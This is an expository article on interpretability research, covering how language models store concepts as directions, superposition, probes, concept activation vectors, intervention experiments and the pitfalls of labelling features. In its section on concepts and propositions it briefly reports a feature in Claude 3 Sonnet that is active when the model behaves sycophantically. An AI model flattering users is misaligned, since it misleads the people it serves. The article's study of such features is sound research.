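# The interpretability gap: translating a model's internal representations into human concepts, and what this means for implanting knowledge

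## Representations, human concepts and the gap between them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It stores what it has learned as numbers, usually billions of them, and nobody assigned them meanings in advance. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what these numbers represent. Researchers often describe their findings in ordinary language, for example that one part of the network responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, or that another tracks how many characters the current line contains. These descriptions are translations, and they can be wrong. The interpretability gap is the difference between what a model represents and what people can correctly state about it in human concepts. This gap matters for understanding a model, and perhaps also for adding a fact to one or correcting a fact it already holds.

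### How a language model processes text

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that in current models runs to thousands of entries. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe each layer as a pair of blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions in the text (in a model that predicts the next token, from earlier ones only). The feed-forward block, also known as the MLP, works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the update at layer *l* is

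x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The running vector x is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so its final value is the original token vector plus everything the layers added. The unembedding matrix then converts that final value into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

The weights are the entries of the matrices inside the blocks. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and one position while processing a particular input. Suppose a model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". While the model is idle, whatever links the tower to Paris can only be in the weights. When the model processes the prompt, its layers use those weights to compute activations, and information about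 Paris appears in the residual stream in time to affect the prediction.

Many researchers picture the feed-forward weights as a memory of keys and values. Each unit has a key vector k and a value vector v. The unit takes the inner product of its key with the residual stream (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to get a number s, and adds s times v back to the stream. The block's output is the sum s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …, with large contributions from the units whose keys match the current input. The key-value memory is an interpretation of this arithmetic, and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts, notes that there is more than one way to separate keys from values.

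### Concepts as directions

A single entry of the residual stream seldom means anything by itself, and there is little reason why it should. An engineer could scramble the entries with any reversible linear map, undo the scrambling in the weights that read them, and get a model with identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look at directions in the space of activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the usual version of the idea. The units that make up a representation are features, each with its own direction W, and an activation is a weighted sum:

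h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where x₁ is how strongly feature 1 is present, and so on. The claim that models represent concepts in this way is the linear representation hypothesis.

Early evidence that models represent features as directions came from word vectors, where taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender had its own direction. The structure of networks also supports the idea, because most of the computation in a layer is linear, so the next layer can pick up a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction. More direct evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation and checks what happens to the output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the best-known case, in which researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude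 3 Sonnet that became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. They forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and when asked about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the linear representation hypothesis covers a family of claims. It can mean that a concept corresponds to a constant offset between pairs of activations, that a linear formula can recover the concept from an activation, that activations are sums of feature directions, or that a concept occupies a flat subspace of several dimensions. Evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the others. In particular, the vector that best reads a concept need not be the vector to add to strengthen it. For example, if two features have directions 60°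 apart, a vector that reads the first and ignores the second must be perpendicular to the second, which puts it 30° away from the first feature's direction.

### More features than dimensions

A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model with a few thousand dimensions could represent only a few thousand features, which seems far too few. But the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Using these overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

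Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. They trained one to compress five features into two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition would also explain why many neurons in larger models respond to several unrelated features, although Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy results would carry over.

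The cost is interference, and a small example makes it visible. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use an arrangement of three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each direction has length 1, and the inner product of any two is −0.5. A feature's reading is the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. Features 2 and 3 are absent, so their nonzero readings are interference. If strengths can never be negative, replacing negative readings with zero gives exactly the right answer when only one feature is present, but not when there are more.

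| True strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Activation | Readings | Readings with negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the middle row, feature 2 is present but reads as zero. Someone who knows the three directions and assumes that as few features as possible are present can still work back from (1.5, 0.87) to strengths of 2 and 1. In the bottom row, the strengths can't be recovered, because three equally strong features produce the same activation as none. Superposition is useful when features are rare enough that such collisions hardly ever occur.

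The reading method partly determines what a researcher can read. Shi and colleagues analyse a still smaller case, two features in opposite directions along one line. As the features become rarer, a decoder that discards negative readings recovers nearly all of their variation, while no linear decoder recovers more than half. This matters for probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to predict a human-labelled property from activations. If a linear probe does badly, the property may be missing from the activation, or it may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract. Trained language models are harder to read than these toy cases, where the directions are given, because nobody knows beforehand what the directions are or how many there are.

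### Features that need more than one direction

Some features need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in calendar order around one circle and the months around another. The paper counts a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. These circles contradict the idea that each concept has a single direction, but they are consistent with looser forms of the linear hypothesis because each circle lies in a flat plane. Similarly, *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) recovered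 visual concepts that typically took up two to four dimensions in vision models.

A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the model does not represent it along a single direction. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires a running count of characters. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Swapping in the average for a different count, within those six dimensions alone, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

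A point between two concepts on a curve may not represent anything in between. If Monday and Tuesday are neighbours on a circle, for example, the stretch between them might be expected to represent Monday evening. Engels and colleagues reported evidence for roughly that reading in Mistral 7B, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested it mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and found little support. Stating a clock time shifted the activation towards the neighbouring day by at most 6.3°, when adjacent days are 44° to 60° apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while pushing it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by an hour or two. The days seem to behave as seven separate states that happen to form a ring. The difference in models may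 explain some of the disagreement, but probably not much, because the output also responded in seven distinct steps in Mistral 7B.

### Human concepts, and three ways to fall short of them

A human concept here means a category that people have and can apply to new cases. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a concept groups many appearances of a thing, so that someone recognises the same bridge in a photograph and in a description in another language. They add that a person can apply a concept correctly or incorrectly. A concept does not need a one-word name, since anyone can understand "fewer than five characters left on this line" and check whether it applies.

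Whether a model's features must match such categories depends partly on how "feature" is defined. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that humans can understand, but noted that a protein-folding system like AlphaFold might detect some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. Under that definition the structure would not be a feature, and the question of whether models represent anything beyond human concepts would be settled without examining any models.

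The word "gap" can mean three different shortfalls. The simplest is that nobody has found the feature yet. The most widely used search tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, but the sum never matches the activation exactly. Shi and colleagues review evidence that the leftover part has predictable structure, so it is not all noise, and that deleting it from a reconstructed piece of a model's computation can severely disrupt the result. Some of what the leftover part contains may turn out to be ordinary once someone isolates it.

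Alternatively, researchers may have found a feature but given it the wrong description. The weekday circle may be an example, if the spaces between the days do not stand for times. A more troubling example comes from a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues summarise. Annotators looked for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in BERT, an earlier language model. They found one in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and 82% for randomly chosen directions, but only 14% for random collections of sentences. People can evidently see a convincing meaning in a direction that has no special role in the model, so a label's plausibility is weak evidence that it is correct.

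The remaining possibility is that no human concept fits. In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) depicts what humans know and what machines encode as two overlapping regions, and focuses on what machines encode but humans don't know. She tried to teach chess experts concepts extracted from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. If such teaching works, it closes the gap by giving people a concept they previously lacked.

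The three problems call for different remedies: a better search, a stricter test of the label, or a new human concept. But they can look the same. A direction that nobody has managed to describe might be a blend of several familiar features that the search failed to separate, or it might have a good description that its first interpreters missed. It makes sense to call the direction alien only after ruling out both.

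This may matter for implanting knowledge as well as for reading it. Activations last only as long as the input that produced them, so a developer who wants a model to retain a new fact has to change its weights. The developer may also need to know how the model stores facts if the new one is to work like those it has learned, coming up in new contexts and combining with what the model already knows.

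## What makes a translation correct, and how it is tested

Suppose a researcher labels a direction "rabbit" because it is active on sentences about rabbits. The label could be wrong because the direction responds to pets in general, or to something in those sentences unrelated to animals. It could also be wrong because the rest of the model doesn't use the direction, even if it responds only to rabbits. A standard for correct translation has to distinguish these errors. Philosophers of cognitive science have worked on such standards for decades, because they face the same problem when saying what a pattern of brain activity stands for.

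### Information, use and misrepresentation

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". Used this way, the word doesn't imply that the activation stands for anything, so a translation has nothing to get right or wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, borrows a stricter sense from philosophy. In her invented example, BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One might explain the mistake by saying that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation only makes sense if some activation in BERT stands for the word's part of speech and has the wrong value here.

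Harding divides the model at the activation under study. The earlier layers compute the activation from the input, and the later layers compute the output from the activation. She then sets three conditions for saying that activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

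She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation and attaches a test to each.

A probe tests for information. Call the property Z and the activation h. The entropy H(Z) measures, in bits, how uncertain Z is before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z|h) measures how uncertain it remains afterwards. The information is the difference:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

A probe's expected prediction loss can't be lower than H(Z|h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about Z. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about whether a noun is singular or plural.

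Later layers may ignore information that a probe can find, so whether the model uses that information must be tested separately. The researcher removes the information about one property, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the way the proposed meaning predicts. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing the information about the noun's grammatical number moves these to 50% each, that is good evidence that the model was using it. If the model switches to "was" at 99%, its output may also be worse, but the change is in tense and is no evidence about number.

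It is difficult to edit one property and leave everything else alone, because one vector carries many properties. An edit aimed at the number of "man" could also damage the information about which noun the verb belongs to, and that damage could be what causes the even split between "is" and "are". Harding suggests training probes for the other properties and accepting an intervention only if their predictions hardly change. Nobody can probe for every property, so the evidence for a translation is always a matter of degree.

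Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting the activation. If an activation in BERT wrongly marks "waltzes" as a verb, changing it until the probes output "noun", while holding other properties steady, should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as acceptable.

This condition is the most disputed of the three. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains why many philosophers want it. Information is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so it is always true, while a representation can be false. A rock conveys information just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. If a state could not be false, its best translation would be a list of everything that activates it. BERT's activation would then never be wrong, because it would mean "a verb, or 'waltzes' in certain sentences".

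Something must therefore determine what the state is supposed to track. *Use and usability* (2026) describes two candidates, the system's task and a usable format. Under the second, if only linearly decodable information counts as usable, the mistakes of the best possible linear decoder may count as misrepresentations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation by themselves explain nothing.

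That may be a reasonable way to decide whether a model has representations, but it is less suitable for translating them. A model can learn a false fact as well as a true one, so anyone checking an implanted fact needs a translation that can be false.

### How closely a unit has to match a concept

A direction can be active on most rabbit sentences and a few others, so a label should come with some statement of how good the match is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, provide one for sparse autoencoders. They treat a concept as a set of examples. They treat a unit, meaning one or more of the autoencoder's neurons that must all be active together, as the set of inputs that activate it. The unit can then match the concept to three degrees:

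- **Detection:** the unit is active on every example of the concept, apart from a negligible share.
- **Separation:** the unit is active on every example and on nothing else in the data.
- **Approximation:** the match also holds in the surrounding activation space, including regions where the data has no points, up to a stated error.

In a collection of 1,000 sentences, 100 of them about rabbits, a unit that is active on all 1,000 trivially detects the concept, while a unit that is active on exactly those 100 separates it. The second unit may still cover large regions of activation space that no sentence in the collection reaches, and new kinds of sentences might land there. Checking only the ten sentences that activate a unit most strongly does not establish even detection, because the other rabbit sentences remain unchecked.

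It also matters whether the researcher starts from the concept or from the unit, because finding a concept in a model is not the same as translating the unit that turned up. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three neurons each cover all the tigers, but one of them also covers cars. A search for "tiger" would successfully find that neuron, but a researcher who started from the neuron would have to translate it as "tiger or car".

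Geometry limits which concepts a unit can match. In the most common design, a neuron divides activation space with one flat boundary. Several neurons together mark out a region with flat sides, which contains every point between any two of its points. If a concept's examples form a ring around another concept's examples, no finite combination of these neurons can separate the ring from its centre. The proofs show which units could exist, but training may not find them.

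These definitions make the information condition more precise, but they don't cover whether the model uses the information. A unit could match "rabbit" perfectly and have no effect on anything the model does. The definitions also treat a concept as its set of examples, so two concepts with the same examples count as one.

### Concepts and propositions

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes translating a model's representations into concepts, such as "Paris", from translating them into propositions, which can be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France". He points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

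Even a translation that gives the full proposition is incomplete, because a model might hold the proposition true, aim to make it true, assign it some probability, or suppose it for the sake of argument. A model processing a novel in which Lyon is the capital of France presumably represents that proposition in some form, but it should still answer "Paris" when a user asks for France's actual capital.

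Philosophers call these relations propositional attitudes, and belief and desire are the standard examples. Whether an AI system can have beliefs is controversial, so Chalmers proposes a looser category that does not require a mind. Even a thermostat qualifies, since it can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. He also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones. A neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. A developer who implants a fact wants the model to have a dispositional attitude of holding it true, and making the concept "Paris" more active is not enough to produce one.

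Chalmers reviews several older experiments that decoded propositions. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network descriptions of a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest", and trained probes to predict whether particular propositions about that world were true. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used similar probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. The probes detected whether there was a black tile on a given square. When the researchers changed the activation to encode a white tile instead, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

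A correct translation must also preserve which concepts go together. If Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in France, a list of active concepts would be the same as if they had swapped countries. In 2024, Feng and colleagues addressed this problem by using one probe for names, one for countries and another for which name goes with which country. In all these experiments, the researchers knew which propositions were true in a small domain. Training a probe requires that knowledge, which is much harder to get for realistic text. It is also unclear how to extend the method from belief-like states to goals or probabilities.

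Sometimes a label describes the model's behaviour rather than anything the model represents. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was sycophantic. But a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. Chalmers notes that the feature may mark a disposition of the model, in which case "sycophancy" could predict the feature's activity very well without being what the feature represents.

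### Rabbits, pets and rhymes

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who studies an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because both are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and either alternative can still fit the answers if that phrase is translated differently. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit all the evidence equally well, which he called the indeterminacy of translation.

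*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a test of what a feature represents. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the word "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the word had appeared in the text. The researchers suspected that these features represented a planned rhyme, so they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word, but only when they intervened at the line break. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

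Further tests can exclude some rival readings and not others:

| Rival to "rabbit" | What could exclude it |
|---|---|
| Pets in general | The direction stays inactive on hamsters and is active on wild rabbits |
| The written word "rabbit" | It is active on descriptions and translations that avoid the word |
| A word the model is about to use | Suppressing it before the word appears leaves the later text unchanged |
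| Something that usually accompanies rabbits, such as carrots | It follows the rabbits in texts where the two come apart |
| Undetached rabbit parts | Probably nothing, since these are present whenever a rabbit is |

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Quine's linguist, who could only observe and question speakers. Chalmers compares Donald Davidson's later version of the interpreter, who also works from behaviour alone, with David Lewis's, who may use every physical fact about the person. Researchers can come close to having every computational fact about an AI system, and they can change its states and run it again. This lets them rule out many rival translations that observation alone could not rule out.

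Testing can't rule out rival translations that predict the same activations and effects in every possible test. These rivals hardly matter for predicting or controlling a model, because they all give the same predictions. Translations whose predictions differ only on inputs nobody has tried are more worrying, as are properties that always occurred together in the training data. Harding suggests looking for inputs that separate such properties, but accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about which one the model represents.

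According to a widely held view in philosophy, what an internal state refers to depends partly on the environment. If the clear liquid on another planet were not H₂O, people there could be in the same internal states as people here and still mean something different by "water". On this view, a complete record of a language model's activations might not be enough to determine whether a direction stands for rabbits or for the way people write about rabbits. Chalmers calls the question of whether models represent words or the world "tricky", though he thinks language models can represent at least the structure of the non-linguistic world. He suggests that, for many purposes, interpreters can use descriptions that don't depend on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here".

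### The Texas experiment

The standard test of a proposed meaning is an intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues give an often-cited example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a connection between the words without representing Texas.

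The researchers first trained a substitute network, with 30 million features, to reproduce what the model's feed-forward blocks do. Its features are rarely active and are easier to label than the blocks' own units. From this network, the researchers drew a graph of which features contributed to which others on this prompt, and they grouped related features under headings such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The graph showed both the two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

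The researchers fixed the labels and groups first, then treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features were active for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

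The swap is stronger evidence than suppression alone. Damaging almost any important part of a model will make its answers worse, but few kinds of damage would make it name the capital of the state the researchers had swapped in. The result also bears on misrepresentation, since the altered internal state acted like "California" on a prompt about Texas. The features might still stand for something narrower, such as "the state whose capital is Sacramento". Asking for the state's largest city after the same swap would help distinguish the two meanings.

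The features belong to the substitute, which limits what the experiment shows about Claude. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare the substitute to a model organism in biology, where researchers study a mouse to draw conclusions about people. If two mechanisms give the same outputs in every test, both count as faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Šekrst and Geld still regard the Dallas experiment as the best available standard, because the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". If the substitute badly misdescribed the original, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear.

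Lindsey and colleagues also note that the substitute leaves some of the original computation unexplained and copies the attention patterns without accounting for them. Their interventions guarantee some of the predicted effects on intermediate features, so they rely mostly on changes in the final output. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

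### Tests that mislead

Examples can mislead when they all come from one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), the study in which annotators saw themes even in random directions, also followed one neuron, number 221, across different kinds of text. In a dataset from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated it were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Across four datasets, the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

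Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupied its own region of BERT's activation space, and sentences on similar subjects sat close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction would therefore tend to resemble one another, whatever the direction did in the model. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a label might describe a unit well within one dataset and fail outside it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the problem may be smaller for neurons that promote one particular next word, especially if the examples come from several kinds of text, but concedes that the illusion could still occur when a neuron's strongest activations all come from one source. Mixing datasets clearly helps, but only with the differences that the mixture includes.

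Interventions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, in which a researcher copies part of an activation, such as its component along one direction, from one run of a model into another. They found that patching can activate a normally inactive pathway, and that this can change the output in the way the proposed meaning predicts.

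A small constructed example shows how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for prompts about Texas and −1 for prompts about California, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output, but is 0 on every normal input. The two activations are then (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the model's real method of finding the capital lies elsewhere. Now copy the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the Texas run into the California run. The component goes from −1/√2 to 1/√2, which adds (1, 1) to the activation:

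(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate has become 1, which may shift the output towards Austin, even though this coordinate normally carries no information about the state. The first coordinate carries that information but has no effect on the output. The diagonal direction combines the two, so it only appears to represent the state.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that some good explanations would count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from the way they had trained and evaluated their interventions. Makelov and colleagues had asked for more evidence that a direction is the one the model really uses, without rejecting the method altogether. In the constructed example, such evidence is easy to get by patching each coordinate separately and checking whether the second one ever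 varies on ordinary inputs. But in a real model, with thousands of dimensions, nobody knows in advance which coordinates to separate.

A feature can also carry information that the model uses only slightly. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A sparse autoencoder produced features that responded very selectively to particular names. Removing such a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with a normal average of 3.73. With fifteen removed at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. The more selective of these features tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56). When the prompts changed in style or content, the features responded much as before, but their effects on the output shrank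 substantially.

This result comes from one task on one small model. A weak effect also doesn't prove that the model doesn't use a feature, since Harding notes that backup mechanisms can mask the effect of an intervention. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone who plans to monitor a model through its features, because a feature can keep responding to the right inputs after its influence on the output has faded.

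A more general problem is that the test can be too flexible. An activation usually preserves most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough probe can learn to compute almost any property of the input, even one the model doesn't compute. Researchers therefore restrict their probes, often to linear ones, and compare them with controls. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that interventions have a similar problem. To test whether a model follows some algorithm, a researcher pairs each step of the algorithm with part of the model's activations, then checks that changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts. If the pairing can use arbitrarily complicated functions, then under fairly mild assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also obtained perfect scores on this test for a language model with random weights, which could not do the task.

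A successful intervention therefore supports a translation only if the researcher has limited how the meaning may relate to the activation. Without a limit, they can find whatever they were looking for. Researchers usually require the relation to be linear, and most of their tools depend on this. But models represent the days of the week on circles and character counts along a curve, which suggests that the limit can't be too strict, since a search for single straight directions would miss such features.

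Even with reasonable limits, more than one explanation may fit. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to search systematically for possible explanations. They found that different sets of components could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single set could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the intervention tests on the same network. These networks are tiny, and it is unclear how many alternative explanations would fit a language model. But nobody could list them all for a large model, so having no known alternative is weak evidence that an explanation is the only one.

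Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and manipulate the network. That seems reasonable for predicting how a model will behave on familiar inputs, but it is less reassuring for changing what the model has learned, because two explanations can fit every test so far and still imply changes to different weights.

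## Searching for a concept that people already have

The most direct way to find a human concept in a model is to collect examples of the concept and check whether the model's activations separate them from other examples. Because the researcher starts with a named concept, they don't have to invent a label for an unfamiliar direction. But the activations may separate the examples because of some unrelated difference between them, which the researcher would then mistake for the concept.

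### Linear probes

The usual tool is the linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical version:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation at one layer and position, μ is the average activation over the training examples, and w is the vector that training adjusts. The inner product gives a score, and σ turns the score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88.

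To train a probe for "true", Poulis and colleagues took 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false. They ran each sentence through the model and saved the activation at the final full stop, the only position where the activation can depend on the whole sentence. They then adjusted w in 1,000 small steps to reduce the average loss, which is −log p for a true sentence and −log(1 − p) for a false one. They trained on 70% of the sentences, tested on the other 30%, and repeated the procedure at every layer. They did not change the model's weights.

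An even simpler method, the mass-mean probe, sets w to the average activation for true sentences minus the average for false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe on true and false statements. Two trained linear probes were the most accurate, a small neural network did worse, and the mass-mean probe did reasonably well. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC. For a truth probe, this is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round, so its scores are informative but don't measure what the probe is labeled as measuring.

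### Concept activation vectors

A probe shows that a concept can be read from an activation. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know whether the concept also affects the output. They worked mainly with image classifiers. To find "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations that the two sets produced. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

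They then asked how much the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activation moved slightly along v. This is the directional derivative:

S = ∇score · v,

where ∇score, the gradient, lists how fast the zebra score changes with each entry of the activation. The gradient differs from picture to picture because the later layers are not linear. The overall result, the TCAV score, is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

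Suppose activations have two entries and v = (0.6, 0.8). Four zebra pictures might give these values:

| Picture | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score doesn't depend on the size of the values, so picture 2 counts as much as picture 1.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures each time, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which "dotted" seemed important for zebras.

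They also tested the method on a task where they could work out the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Removing the captions at test time showed whether a network had relied on them. For cabs, the networks relied mostly on the image, however often the captions were wrong. For cucumbers, they sometimes relied on the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. When 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision, they correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time.

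A concept activation vector can also show that a model and an expert use the same concept differently. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, the concept of a certain kind of aneurysm scored fairly high for the mildest grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe one. The network did often grade mild cases too severely.

But the vector stands for whatever distinguishes the chosen examples. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes. The vector apparently represented the executives' suits or ties, so a high TCAV score for "chief executive" might mean only that the network responds to formal clothing.

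### What high accuracy leaves open

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect in the early language model ELMo. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

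| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the large network could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

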